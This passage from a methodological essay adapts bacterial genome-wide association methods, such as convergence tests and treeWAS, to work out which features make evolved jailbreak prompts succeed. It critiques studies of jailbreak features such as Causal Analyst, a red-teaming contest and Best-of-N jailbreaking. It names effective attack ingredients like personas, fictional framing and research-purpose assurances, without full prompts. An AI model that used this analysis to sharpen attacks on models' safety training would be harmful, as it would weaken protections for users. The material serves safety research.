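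Researchers also have to keep the feature they want to test out of the distance measure. Suppose fictional settings arise separately in three families. An embedding may place all the fictional prompts together because they read like stories. The tree will then show a single origin and hide the repeated origins, which were the best evidence that the setting matters. A researcher could remove the fictional passages before measuring distances. An earlier version of Shelar and Desell's system grouped prompts partly by the target's responses, which may help a search but would build the outcome into the tree.

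### How errors in the tree affect claims about drivers

Splitting a family is probably the most dangerous error, because it creates false evidence. In the invented tree, the greeting and the fictional setting arose together once. If a reconstruction scattered the successful prompts across three branches, both features would seem to have arisen three times, each time followed by success. The greeting would then appear to cause success, with three independent cases supporting that conclusion.

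Wrongly merging families can instead hide real independent origins and make a well-supported driver look like a feature that arose only once.

A misplaced root affects some methods more than others. Under Brownian motion, the slope from independent contrasts depends only on the path lengths between tips, so moving the root doesn't change it. But a root placed inside a successful family can make a late feature look ancestral and its absence elsewhere look like a loss. Any claim about which features the root had, or about whether a feature appeared before success did, therefore depends on placing the root correctly.

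Researchers could measure these errors by hiding a recorded tree and trying to recover it:

1. Take a search log with full parentage, and remove the parent links and dates. Remove most of the failed prompts and many of the intermediate ones too, because wild collections lack them.
2. Rebuild the tree with several text distances and methods, choosing all the settings without looking at the record.
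3. Compare random sets of four prompts. There are three ways to split four prompts into two pairs, so guessing would match the recorded tree a third of the time.
4. Check the root, and count the independent origins of each feature on both trees.
5. Run the planned test for drivers on both trees and see whether it picks out the same features.

The origin counts matter more than the overall score, because a tree can have most sets of four right and still split the one family that contains the feature of interest. If the log includes children with several parents, the comparison should either use a graph that allows multiple parents or exclude those children and report how many there were.

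No published study appears to have done this for attack prompts. A good result would show only the best accuracy to expect on wild attacks, because people who write attacks by hand copy from sources that no collection contains. A bad result would be more conclusive, because if a method can't count origins correctly when one program generated the whole family, its counts for wild attacks are not evidence about which features cause safety failures.

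## Association tests on a tree: looking for repeated origins

Microbiologists looking for the mutations that cause drug resistance face the same problem as a researcher with a family of successful prompts. Bacteria mostly reproduce by copying themselves, so when one cell acquires a resistance mutation and a drug kills its competitors, all of the cell's other mutations spread too.

A genome-wide association study compares many genomes to find genetic variants associated with a trait. In humans, recombination separates most variants over the generations, so an association points to a short stretch of chromosome. Saber and Shapiro (2020), in *Benchmarking bacterial genome-wide association study methods using simulated genomes and phenotypes*, explain that the tuberculosis bacterium hardly recombines, so most of its genome is inherited together and a simple study would link all the variants in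 it to the trait. *Feature selection and aggregation for antibiotic resistance GWAS in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* warns that any statistical learning method could mistake the markers of a clade for causes of resistance.

### Counting origins instead of carriers

Convergence-based tests count how many times a mutation arose rather than how many bacteria carry it. A mutation that arose on ten branches counts ten times, while one that arose once counts once, even if 1,000 descendants inherited it. *A phylogeny-based sampling strategy and power calculator informs genome-wide associations study design* (Farhat, Shapiro and colleagues, 2014) argues that this avoids false associations due to shared ancestry, because the count includes only changes that coincide with separate appearances of the trait.

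One such test, phyC, dates from a 2013 study of 123 tuberculosis strains. For each mutation, it counts the branches where the mutation arises and the trait is present at the lower end. It then moves the mutation's origins to random branches, favouring longer ones, and counts again. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random counts at least as high as the observed count.

*Hogwash* (Saund and Snitkin, 2020) describes a free software package that contains phyC and two newer tests. The Synchronous Test is stricter than phyC because it counts only branches on which the mutation and the trait both change. The Continuous Test is for traits measured on a scale, such as a success rate. All three drop any mutation that arose only once, so they cannot test the single-origin features that cause false correlations in other methods.

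When Saund and Snitkin ran the package on simulated data, the tests worked better for traits scattered across the tree than for traits that closely followed it. The Continuous Test found significant associations only for scattered traits. Associations with a prompt's success are therefore harder to detect when closely related prompts tend to succeed or fail together.

Farhat and colleagues also propose a simpler design. For each strain with the trait, they pick its closest relative without the trait, then count how often each mutation appears across these pairs. If the members of a pair differ at $s$ of $k$ sites on average, a site unrelated to the trait should differ in about $ns/k$ of $n$ pairs. Suppose a researcher codes 300 features in ten pairs of prompts, each made up of a successful prompt and its closest failed relative. On average, the successful prompt has 15 features that its relative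 lacks. If these extra features were random and equally likely, a given feature would be an extra in 0.5 pairs on average, and in five or more pairs only about 0.006% of the time.

### How treeWAS works

Collins and Didelot (2018), in *A phylogenetic method to perform genome-wide association studies in microbes*, combine an origin-counting score with two others in a program called treeWAS. It has six steps:

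1. Build a tree from the genomes, or load one that another program has built.
2. For each variant, find the smallest number of changes on the tree that could have produced its present distribution.
3. Simulate at least ten times as many variants as the real data contain. Each simulated variant gets a number of changes drawn from the counts in step 2 and placed on random branches, with longer branches more likely. The tree and the trait stay as they are.
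4. Estimate which ancestors had the trait and which had each variant.
5. Score how strongly each variant, real or simulated, is associated with the trait.
6. Set a threshold high in the distribution of simulated scores, and report the real variants that exceed it.

The simulated variants have no connection to the trait, so their scores show how high a variant can score through ancestry and chance alone. If most bacteria with the trait belong to one large clade, a simulated variant that happens to arise on that clade's founding branch will get a high score. Such scores raise the threshold for the real variants.

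The default threshold is a p-value such as 0.01, divided by the number of variants and again by three because there are three scores. With ten simulated variants for each real one, only 0.03 simulated scores should exceed this threshold on average. That is too few to estimate the threshold well, so it would be sensible to simulate many more variants. For prompts this adds little work, because simulated features need no answers from the target. A complete log would also supply the tree and the ancestors, replacing steps 1 and 4.

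The three scores detect different patterns. Let $p$ be 1 if a prompt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $g$ be 1 if the prompt has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.

The **terminal score** uses only the tips. A tip matches if it has both the feature and success, or neither. With $n$ tips, the score is

$$S_1 = \frac{|\,\text{matching tips} - \text{mismatched tips}\,|}{n}.$$

The **simultaneous score** uses the changes along each branch, from the ancestor's values ($p_a$, $g_a$) to the descendant's ($p_d$, $g_d$):

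$$S_2 = \Big|\sum_{\text{branches}} (p_a-p_d)(g_a-g_d)\Big|.$$

A branch adds 1 if the feature and success appear together or disappear together, and subtracts 1 if one appears as the other disappears. If only one of them changes, the branch adds nothing.

The **subsequent score** measures how much of the tree has the feature and success in agreement:

$$S_3 = \Big|\sum_{\text{branches}} \big(\tfrac43 p_a g_a + \tfrac23 p_a g_d + \tfrac23 p_d g_a + \tfrac43 p_d g_d - p_a - p_d - g_a - g_d + 1\big)\Big|.$$

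A branch adds 1 to the score if the feature and success agree all along it and subtracts 1 if they disagree throughout. It adds 1/3 if they appear or disappear together, and nothing if only one changes. This score can detect a feature that appears one generation before success does, which the simultaneous score would miss.

A variant needs to pass the threshold on only one of the scores. Collins and Didelot report the scores separately because each suggests a different history.

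### How reliable the tests are

Collins and Didelot compared treeWAS with six other methods on 400 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 100 individuals and 10,000 genetic positions, ten of which were associated with the trait. In the main set of 80 datasets, treeWAS usually reported at most one false positive, and 92% of its findings were correct. The closest competitor, which sorts the bacteria into clusters and makes comparisons within each cluster, found almost as many true associations, but only 56% of its findings were correct. One method avoided false positives as well as treeWAS did, but it almost never found any associations.

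These conditions suited treeWAS. The trait changed 14 times per tree on average, so there were many repeated origins to find. Collins and Didelot also simulated the unrelated positions much as treeWAS simulates its own variants, by placing changes on random branches. The low rate of false positives therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

A later test by other researchers was less favourable to treeWAS. In *Genome-wide association, prediction and heritability in bacteria with application to Streptococcus pneumoniae*, Mallawaarachchi, Tonkin-Hill and colleagues (2022) simulated traits for 1,047 real genomes. Genes explained only 10% to 50% of the variation in each trait, and the rest was noise. treeWAS found 23.8% of the true causes and rejected 99.6% of the other variants. The researchers' own method, a regression with a term for shared ancestry, found 43.3% and rejected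 98.6%.

Rejecting 99.6% of 134,383 variants still leaves about 540 false positives per dataset, compared with three or four true causes found. Many of the false positives were presumably variants that the bacteria had inherited along with a true cause.

The results of treeWAS also changed with the sample. When Mallawaarachchi and colleagues analysed how long infections lasted, treeWAS reported three variants in two genes. After they added more genomes from the same infections, bringing the total to 1,612, it reported nine associations, none in those two genes.

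Other popular methods do badly when bacteria are strongly clonal, meaning that they rarely recombine. Saber and Shapiro simulated 3,000 genomes, without selection, at several rates of recombination. At the lowest rate, the best method found about 75% of the true causes, but only about 8% of its findings were correct. Another method's share of correct findings fell from 36% at the highest rate to less than 0.1% at the lowest. They concluded that in such populations it may only be possible to identify the lineages associated with the trait. They did not test phyC or treeWAS, which take too long to run on large samples, so the benchmark doesn't show whether counting origins would have helped.

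Better evidence that repeated origins are useful comes from *PowerBacGWAS* (Coll, Gouliouris and colleagues, 2022), which used real bacterial genomes to estimate how large a study needs to be. In one species, it compared mutations that each occurred in 10% of the genomes. Detecting those that had arisen 50 to 100 times took half as many genomes as detecting those that had arisen one to five times. The pattern was similar in every population studied.

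Findings from real bacteria vary in reliability. Collins and Didelot applied treeWAS to penicillin resistance in 171 meningitis bacteria, and all 162 sites it reported were in a single gene already known to cause resistance. But *Whole genome sequencing, analyses of drug resistance-conferring mutations, and correlation with transmission* describes a convergence test that found four regions in tuberculosis strains from Hanoi, none of which reappeared in a second set of strains from KwaZulu-Natal. All four involve a family of repetitive genes that Farhat and colleagues leave out of their own analysis because sequencing software may misread them. If the software misread these genes the same way in several strains, the error could look like a repeated mutation.

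Biologists generally treat such findings as candidates for laboratory experiments. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bacterial genome-wide association studies*, note that most of the variants these studies have linked to disease remain untested. Laboratory work can also come first. *An evolutionary functional genomics approach identifies novel candidate regions* used laboratory evidence to find regions that affect resistance to the drug isoniazid, then applied phyC to 4,762 genomes to see which regions mattered in patients.

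### Sixteen attacks

Suppose a researcher has 16 attack prompts at the tips of a tree with 30 branches of equal length. Eight prompts succeed and eight fail. Success arose on four branches. One leads to a clade of five successful prompts, and the other three each lead to a single successful prompt. Feature A arose once, on the branch leading to the clade, and all five prompts inherited it. Feature B arose separately on each of the other three success branches. No failed prompt has either feature.

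For A, 13 tips match (five with both the feature and success, eight with neither) and three don't, so the terminal score is $(13-3)/16 = 0.625$. For B, 11 match and five don't.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts with the feature | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Terminal score | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Subsequent score | 26.3 | 11 |
| Simultaneous score | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of an equal or higher simultaneous score | 13% | 0.1% |

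A leads on the terminal and subsequent scores because its clade is large, and B leads on the simultaneous score. The last row gives the probability of each feature's result if its origins fell on random branches. Success arose on four of the 30 branches, so A's single origin would fall on one of them with probability $4/30$. Four of the 4,060 ways to choose three branches from 30 use only those branches, so the chance that all three of B's origins would fall on them is about 1 in 1,000.

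The result also depends on the choice of test. The Synchronous Test would give B the same 0.1%, but phyC counts every branch that ends in a successful prompt, including the eight inside the clade, for a total of 12. Three random origins would all land on those 12 branches about 5% of the time, so B would look much less remarkable under phyC.

A could still be a driver. Perhaps it works in every prompt, but the search found it only once because there was then little reason to look elsewhere. The simultaneous score measures how often the search repeated an event, not how much the feature raises success.

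The evidence for B is stronger but incomplete. Something else may have changed on the same three branches, and B can't explain why the other five prompts succeeded. If a researcher can remove only one feature and test again, B is the better choice based on the tree. But A is in more of the successful prompts, so removing it might reveal more about this family.

### Success and the judge

A prompt search selects for success, which is also the trait under study. Farhat and colleagues point out that selection often helps association tests in bacteria, because a drug favours resistance mutations wherever they arise. A prompt search, however, can stop exploring once it finds something that works. If it breeds mainly from its first success, other lineages get few chances to succeed independently, and the population becomes strongly clonal, with one large clade. If it keeps breeding from many seeds,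 including ones that still fail, success has more chances to arise again.

Selection also makes successful lineages longer, which gives them more time to accumulate features. The simultaneous score is fairly robust to this, because a feature that appears later within a successful clade adds nothing to it. The subsequent score is more vulnerable, because such a feature coincides with success along every later branch.

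Errors by the judge may be a bigger problem. Farhat and colleagues say that a study of this kind needs a trait that researchers can measure "with negligible error". Yuan and colleagues checked a judge against human raters and found that it accepted a quarter of the failures as successes. In the example, if all 11 prompts outside the large clade had really failed, that judge would still have accepted about three of them, so all three of B's apparent successes could be mistakes.

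Such mistakes create false origins of success, and convergence tests give the most weight to repeated origins. The clade of five is harder to explain by judge error. If all five prompts had really failed and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would have accepted all five only 0.1% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because related prompts get similar answers. The clade is therefore better evidence that the attack works, although the single prompts, if they really succeeded, would be better evidence of why it works.

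B might also affect only the judge, not the target. Before trusting a repeated origin, a researcher should retest the prompts and have a person or a different judge read the answers. In this example, that means checking only three prompts.

### Copied passages

A variant can appear on several branches without having arisen several times. *Characterizing the genetic basis of bacterial phenotypes using genome-wide association studies* lists gene transfer, recombination and repeated mutation as ways the same variant can reach different lineages. Only repeated mutation creates the variant anew.

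Merging two prompts is similar to gene transfer, so a researcher should count a feature as new only if none of the prompt's parents had it.

Collins and Didelot found that treeWAS coped fairly well with recombination. As recombination became more common, the average number of false positives per dataset rose only from about zero to about one, though treeWAS also missed more of the true causes. But in both the test data and the program's own simulations, each unrelated position changed independently of the others, whereas all the features in a passage copied between prompts move together. If a passage contains both a fictional setting and a greeting, and adding it makes three different prompts succeed, both features get a simultaneous score of 3.

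For example, many of the 162 sites in the penicillin result probably arrived together, because the bacteria acquire altered versions of the resistance gene through recombination. The sites led treeWAS to the right gene, but they are not 162 separate causes. Similarly, a passage that helps three unrelated prompts is good evidence that something in it works, but a researcher would have to test its parts separately to find out what.

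### Operators that add the same thing

Repeated origins are good evidence only if the feature could have arisen on other branches instead. In a prompt search, a mutation operator may add the same features every time it runs. Suppose one operator always adds B and rewrites the opening of the prompt. B's three origins would then be three uses of that operator, and the new opening would explain success as well as B does.

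One way to test for this is to compare branches on which the same operator acted. Suppose the operator made ten of the 30 changes, added B in three of them, and produced success in exactly those three. There are 120 ways to choose three changes from ten, so the probability of this match by chance is 1 in 120, or 0.8%. This is weaker evidence than the original 0.1%, but the operator can no longer explain the result. If the operator added B every time, there would be no branches without that addition to compare.

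Some features also arise far more often than others. A language model that tends to write politely might add a greeting on 12 of the 30 branches. If those 12 branches were random, there would be about a 16% chance that they included at least three of the four where success arose. The greeting would then have a simultaneous score at least as high as B's, even if it had no effect on success. A test like those in hogwash would allow for this, because it keeps each feature's number of origins the same when it moves them around the tree. The treeWAS threshold comes from all simulated features together, so if most of them arose once or twice, a score of 3 would look extraordinary even for a common feature. Researchers who use treeWAS on prompts should therefore compare each feature with simulated features that arose about as often.

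The count across matched pairs has the same weakness, since it assumes every feature is equally likely to appear. The failed children in a log are a better baseline because they show how often the rewriting model adds each feature when the result doesn't work.

### Deciding what counts as one feature

DNA has natural units for geneticists to compare, but a person or a language model has to decide which features a prompt has. Knowing which prompts succeeded can bias the coder's decisions. Someone who suspects that fictional settings work may notice a faint one in a successful prompt and overlook it in a failed one. In a convergence test, this would add a false origin of the feature among the successful prompts, where it would count as evidence that the feature matters. The coder should therefore not see which prompts succeeded, and a second coder should check a sample.

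The breadth of the categories can change the result even more. Hogwash lets users group related mutations, such as all those in the same gene. Three mutations in a gene that each arose once are then counted as one altered gene with three origins. Grouping can also increase a study's statistical power. Coll and colleagues found that testing whole genes required fewer genomes than testing individual mutations. Saund and Snitkin warn that the benefit depends on grouping variants that affect the trait in the same direction.

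In the example, suppose A is a story set in the past and B is a story set in the future. If the coder treats both as fictional settings, the combined feature arose on all four branches where success arose and nowhere else. Its terminal score is 1, its simultaneous score is 4, and the chance of such a match is 1 in 27,405. This would be strong evidence if the researcher had chosen the category in advance, but the calculation would mean very little if the researcher chose it to fit a pattern already noticed.

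### Testing hundreds of features

A single feature that arose three times at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching B's perfect score. If the researcher tested 300 such features, 0.3 of them would match it on average, and at least one would do so in about a quarter of such studies.

The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With a 5% error rate and 300 features, each feature would need a p-value below 0.017%, and B would not meet that threshold. The default threshold in treeWAS is stricter, about 0.001% for 300 features. Hogwash instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. This helps when many features have strong results, but if B were the only such feature, the usual procedure would require the same 0.017%.

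Dropping features that arose only once is a fair way to reduce the number of tests, because it doesn't depend on which prompts succeeded. If 250 of the 300 features had a single origin, 50 would remain and the limit would rise to 0.1%. B would then barely pass, but A would be dropped without being tested.

A larger tree helps much more. Suppose success arose on 20 of 200 branches, and a feature arose six times, each time on one of those 20. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 2 million, which would pass any of these corrections.

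The Bonferroni correction is too strict when features tend to occur together, because 300 overlapping features amount to fewer than 300 independent tests. Mallawaarachchi and colleagues accounted for overlapping variants by shuffling the trait 500 times, recording the highest result across all variants each time, and setting the threshold at the 25th highest of those 500 results. A version for prompts would leave every feature in place and move the origins of success to random branches. This would account for features that the rewriting model tends to add together, but it would still give B and the new opening the same result if they always appeared together.

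## Feature studies that ignore ancestry

Most research on why attacks succeed does not trace which prompts were derived from others. Researchers collect prompts, label their features and look for features that correlate with success, treating each attempt as independent evidence.

The simplest feature studies count words. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) lists the most common keywords in a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. "OpenAI" appeared 107 times, which the paper suggests may reflect arguments about the company's policies. The name of a popular persona appeared 62 times. People freely copy and alter persona prompts, so both counts may partly reflect which prompts people copied.

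### Causal Analyst

*A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Causal Analyst, a system designed to identify the features that directly cause harmful answers.

The study used 100 attack templates, each with a blank for a harmful request. Some templates disguise the text, some redirect the model's task, and some set up a character or scenario. Combining every template with each of 50 requests gave 5,000 prompts, and sending those to seven models gave 35,000 attempts. A language model labelled each answer as harmful, a warning, a refusal, guidance or neutral, with more than one label allowed. It was instructed to apply Chinese law and values, and one example of a harmful answer is an insult to a celebrity, so "harmful" covers more here than in most attack tests.

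Pan and colleagues then recorded 37 features. Simple programs measured some of them, such as length, and GPT-4o judged others, such as tone. A neural network learned a causal graph from the features and answers. The matrix $A$ represents this graph, and $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the arrow from item $i$ to item $j$.

A causal graph of this kind can't contain loops, because nothing can be its own cause. Causal Analyst enforces this with the condition

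$$\operatorname{tr}\big[(I+\alpha\,A\circ A)^m\big]-m=0.$$

Here $m = 42$ is the number of items (37 features and five kinds of answer), $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and $A\circ A$ is $A$ with every strength squared. Multiplying the matrix by itself combines arrows into chains, and the trace (tr) adds up the chains that return to their starting point. With only two items, the left-hand side is $2\alpha^2a_{12}^2a_{21}^2$, which is zero only if at least one of the two arrows is missing.

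The final graph has 213 arrows. The paper lists the same five main direct causes for harmful answers and for answers with warnings: the type of disguise, a positive character, a background task, the number of steps in the task and the amount of background information. Pan and colleagues chose these five by how often they co-occur, not by the size of their effect, so a common feature with little or no effect could rank highly.

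They also tested whether the graph was useful by training a model to rewrite failed prompts to strengthen the supposed causes. The rewrites raised the success rate from 23.7% to 28.0% on Qwen and from 14.3% to 15.1% on LLaMA 3. Padding the prompts to a similar length raised Qwen's rate to 24.7% at most and slightly lowered LLaMA 3's, so length alone doesn't explain the gains.

The experiment lacks a control in which the rewrite strengthens features not identified from the graph. If that worked equally well, using the graph to choose features would have had no benefit. The rewriting model was also trained to restore weakened versions of the original templates, so on these prompts it may just have put back familiar wording. That less easily explains its gains on two public sets of harmful requests, where Baichuan2's rate, for example, rose from 11.0% to 26.8%.

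### How many templates are independent?

Every template was tried with the same requests and models, so an easy request can't make one template's features look good. Each template's success rate is also fairly precise because it is based on 350 attempts.

But a positive character in a template appears in all 350 of those attempts. Such a feature varies only across the 100 templates, no matter how many requests and models the researchers add. If attempts that share a template have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 494, not 35,000.

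The templates may also be related to one another. Pan and colleagues took some from public sources, including AutoDAN, and wrote others by hand. They give one example from each of the three groups, and two of the three end with nearly the same assurance that the request is for research. Perhaps one person wrote both, or the line in both came from an older prompt. None of the 37 features is specifically about this assurance, but it could count as background information, which is on the list of direct causes. If the assurance helps, Pan and colleagues may have attributed its effect to background information in general.

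Suppose the 100 templates came from only 20 original prompts, and each feature was either in all the descendants of an original or in none. That would leave 20 independent observations, too few to estimate the effects of 37 features without further assumptions.

Pan and colleagues compared their graph, which has 213 arrows, with graphs from two standard algorithms, PC and DirectLiNGAM. Their graph contains all 174 of PC's arrows, and DirectLiNGAM's 381 arrows include all 213 of theirs. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because all three methods used the same templates and treated attempts as independent.

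The effect of ignoring ancestry is easiest to calculate for PC, which begins by checking whether each pair of variables is correlated. With 30,000 independent attempts, a correlation of 0.011 is significant at the 5% level, but with 100 independent templates it would have to be about 0.20. Two unrelated features spread at random over 100 templates typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. If the attempts are treated as independent, the first check would therefore find a significant correlation in roughly nine in ten unrelated pairs. Later checks, which control for other features, would remove some of these pairs.

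### Splitting the data by family

Pan and colleagues used 30,000 attempts for training and 5,000 for validation, and balanced the two sets by type of answer. They do not mention keeping each template's attempts in a single set. If they split the attempts at random apart from this balancing, each template would have about 300 attempts in the training set and 50 in the validation set.

Almost every validation prompt would also appear word for word in the training set, because each prompt went to seven models and the system's classifier receives only the prompt. A validation prompt would be new to the classifier only if its six other copies were also in the validation set, and the chance of that is $(1/7)^6$, or about 1 in 118,000.

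The classifier's F1 score was 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. With such a split, the score would mostly reflect how well the classifier memorized the templates.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) show in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* how much the split between training and test data can matter. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether an attack would succeed from a model's internal representation of the prompt. In data with equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% on two others. These tests used a random split, with every attack method in both the training and test data.

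The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and held each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the unseen method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. Results were consistently better only on a Mistral model. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. The probes may also have learned to identify each method and associate it with its success rate. Both explanations could be partly true, and either would make accuracy on a random split a misleading guide to accuracy on new attacks. Detectors of malicious prompts have the same weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) reports that one detector's score fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on datasets held out of training (random guessing scores 0.5).

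A researcher should keep each family of evolved prompts, meaning a seed and all its descendants, on the same side of the split. A prompt with parents in two families belongs to both, so the researcher has to put both families on the same side or leave the prompt out. If a search recombines prompts often, keeping families together could put nearly all the prompts on one side.

### The shuffling test

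Pan and colleagues tested whether their graph reflects real relationships by shuffling the data so that features no longer matched the answers, then training the system again. The number of arrows in the graph fell from 213 to 78, and the F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.66. A score of 0.66 may indicate no skill, since a classifier that labels everything positive scores 0.67 when half the labels are positive.

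The paper also reports that turning one graph into the other takes 135 changes, each adding, removing or reversing an arrow. This is exactly 213 minus 78, so the 78 surviving arrows must all have been in the original graph. They probably connect features to one another, because shuffling the answers leaves those relationships intact. The test therefore provides no evidence that those arrows are causal.

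For the other arrows, the result depends on how Pan and colleagues shuffled the data, which they do not specify. Suppose a feature has no effect on success and appears in 50 of 100 templates. The templates' success rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. By chance alone, the average success rates of templates with and without the feature will typically differ by about 4 points.

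Shuffling the 35,000 attempts one at a time would spread the successes almost evenly over the templates, reducing the typical difference to about 0.5 points. An accidental gap of 4 points would then look too large to be chance, and about four in five useless features would appear significant at the 5% level.

If Pan and colleagues shuffled attempts one at a time, they removed the clustering by template along with any effects of the features. The graph could then have lost its arrows even if none of the 37 features mattered. The test would show that some templates work better than others, but not why.

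A better test moves whole templates:

1. Leave each template's features as they are.
2. Treat its 350 outcomes as a block, with requests and models in a fixed order, and give the block to a randomly chosen template. Each template receives one block.
3. Run the whole analysis again and record the result, such as the number of arrows that lead to harmful answers.
4. Repeat many times, and see how often the shuffled data give a result at least as strong as the real data.

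This shuffling breaks the link between features and outcomes but preserves the differences between templates, requests and models. Training takes about two and a quarter hours on one graphics card, and 19 shuffles are enough for a test at the 5% level, so the whole test would take only about two days.

Related templates require larger blocks. If all members of a family share a feature, the researcher should exchange outcomes between whole families, which works best when the families are similar in size. If the feature varies within families, it is better to shuffle templates within each family, because this compares close relatives.

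Shuffling whole families also shows when there is too little evidence for any test. If five of ten families have a feature, there are 252 ways to assign it, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.4%. If three of six do, there are only 20 ways, so even a perfect match between the feature and success has a p-value of 5%.

### What a causal graph has to assume

Even with independent templates, a graph learned from existing data is causal only under certain assumptions, most importantly that no unmeasured cause affects both a feature and the outcome. Common ancestry makes such a cause likely. For example, later templates may have inherited both a positive character and an effective phrase from an older one. If nobody labelled the phrase, the graph would attribute its effect to the character.

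These methods also assume that the data contain enough variation to separate the features. Some of the 37 features overlap by definition, since any template with a positive character also has a character. If nearly all the characters are positive, the data can't show whether the positive description matters or any character would have the same effect.

Pan and colleagues supplied some of the graph's structure themselves, through rules that allow 628 of the 1,764 possible arrows. One rule allows arrows from features to answers but not the reverse, which is safe because the prompt comes first. Another forbids arrows between features from different groups of templates, such as a disguise and a character, because Pan and colleagues consider these independent strategies. But two such features may appear together because someone copied both from an old prompt. The graph can't represent that explanation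 because it has no node for ancestry.

Causal Analyst's list is still a useful set of candidate causes. For instance, the number of steps in a task is a plausible one that researchers can vary directly, but the study does not establish that it is a cause in the templates where it was found.

### A contest with 48 participants

Attacks written by people have the same problem, except that they share a participant instead of a template. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked one model, Minerva-7B, in two-hour sessions. The researchers labelled 1,364 conversations using a taxonomy of seven families of attack. The attack succeeded in 185 conversations (13.6%).

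Data poisoning, which means feeding the model false or gradually escalating context during the conversation, was the most successful named family of techniques. It succeeded in 34 of 198 conversations (17.2%). Encoding and obfuscation was the least successful, at 13 of 139 (9.4%). Conversations with no recognisable technique succeeded 6.4% of the time, and those that relied on ready-made triggers from automated searches succeeded 23.5% of the time.

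If all the conversations were independent, two families chosen in advance would differ by as much as the best and weakest families do about 4% of the time by chance. But these two are the extremes of seven, so chance would produce a gap this large more often than that.

The conversations are also unlikely to be independent. Each participant produced 28 on average, and people tend to reuse wording that has worked. Some participants were probably more skilled than others. Giarrusso and colleagues call the 1,364 items "branches" of conversations, which suggests that some share their opening messages and so have a common ancestor. If attempts by the same person within a family had a correlation of only 0.1, the 4% would rise to about 7% with each family's attempts spread evenly over the participants, and higher with an uneven spread.

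The mix of tasks could also explain the gap. Participants worked in groups on assigned tasks, and one task had a success rate of 48%, which the researchers say skewed the overall results. Suppose two families are equally effective, each with a success rate of 48% on that task and 10% on the others. A family with a fifth of its attempts on the easy task would succeed 17.6% of the time overall, and a family with none would succeed 10% of the time, a difference almost as large as the gap in the contest.

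Most conversations also have several labels. The seven families' counts add up to 2,296, so the same success often counts towards more than one family. Versions of DAN, a well-known persona prompt, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations. Since these are all versions of a single prompt, the result is evidence about that prompt but only weak evidence about the techniques it combines.

A fairer analysis would compare families within the same task and resample whole participants to calculate the margins of error. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, which has 47,408 ratings of answers to 726 prompts, shows how much such corrections can matter. In its mixed model, the variance was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between raters, so two people's ratings of answers to the same prompt have a correlation of about 0.5.

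Every prompt went to all four target models, so the study could compare models precisely, with standard errors of about 0.07. The standard errors for attack strategies were at least 0.41, because each prompt used only one strategy. The paper describes role play, refusal suppression and strategic framing as effective, but only role play was significantly better than the baseline strategy of adding noise. Even these standard errors may be too small, because the 26 people who wrote the prompts produced about 28 each and the statistical model does not account for differences between writers.

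### Random variations without a lineage

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) provide a useful contrast in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* because their attacks were not bred from one another. They randomly changed the characters of a harmful request, trying up to 10,000 versions until one succeeded. Each version came directly from the original request, so no success could inherit features from an earlier one.

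Hughes and colleagues gave language models lists of successful and failed versions and asked them to describe each group. The models identified no difference. This is weak evidence that most of the patterns in evolved attacks come from inheritance, because a language model could easily miss a small statistical difference, such as slightly more capital letters in the successful versions.

The labels were also noisy. When the researchers sent successful text prompts again, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. A prompt that works 30% of the time will usually count as a failure if it is tried only once, so the two lists probably contained many similar prompts.

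The relative difficulty of the requests was much more consistent across most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Attempts at the same request are therefore related too, even when they share no template or author. A study that tests a feature mainly on easy requests will overestimate its effect, a problem that Causal Analyst's design avoids.

Optimised attacks, by contrast, can have very strong patterns. Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, labelled 20 prompts from an optimised search and found the same two structural devices in all of them, compared with one in 20 prompts written without the search. Xu warns that this labelling is "not intended to establish causality". All the optimised prompts were also in a Chinese dialect, but the dialect seems to explain little of their success. Plain translations into dialects or classical Chinese succeeded at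 most 8% of the time, while the same kind of search succeeded at least 98% of the time in standard Mandarin.

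## Experiments that remove, restore or combine features

All the comparisons so far used prompts as people or search programs wrote them, so a suspected feature usually appeared with others. A researcher who has a prompt's text can change only that feature and send the prompt again.

Researchers can remove, restore or combine features in a prompt, which is rarely possible with a species. An edit takes seconds, the target model can start every new conversation in the same state, and a complete log contains every ancestor word for word. Editing also works for features that arose only once or that every attack in a family shares.

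| Design | What the researcher compares | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | A successful attack with and without the feature | How much this attack depends on the feature |
| Insertion | An ancestor that lacked the feature, with and without it | Whether the feature raises success without the later changes |
| Factorial | Every combination of two or more features | How each feature's effect depends on the others |
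| Replay | New searches started from different stored ancestors | When the lineage became likely to produce a successful attack |

### Removing a feature and putting it back

Microbiologists already have a standard for showing that a gene causes a trait. *Next-generation microbiology* (Kobras, Fenton and Sheppard, 2021) restates three requirements derived from rules Stanley Falkow set out in 1988. Bacteria with the genetic variant should show the trait, changing the gene should change the trait, and restoring the gene should bring the trait back. The paper calls this a gold standard that some studies can't fully meet, especially when a trait has many small causes or the genes interact.

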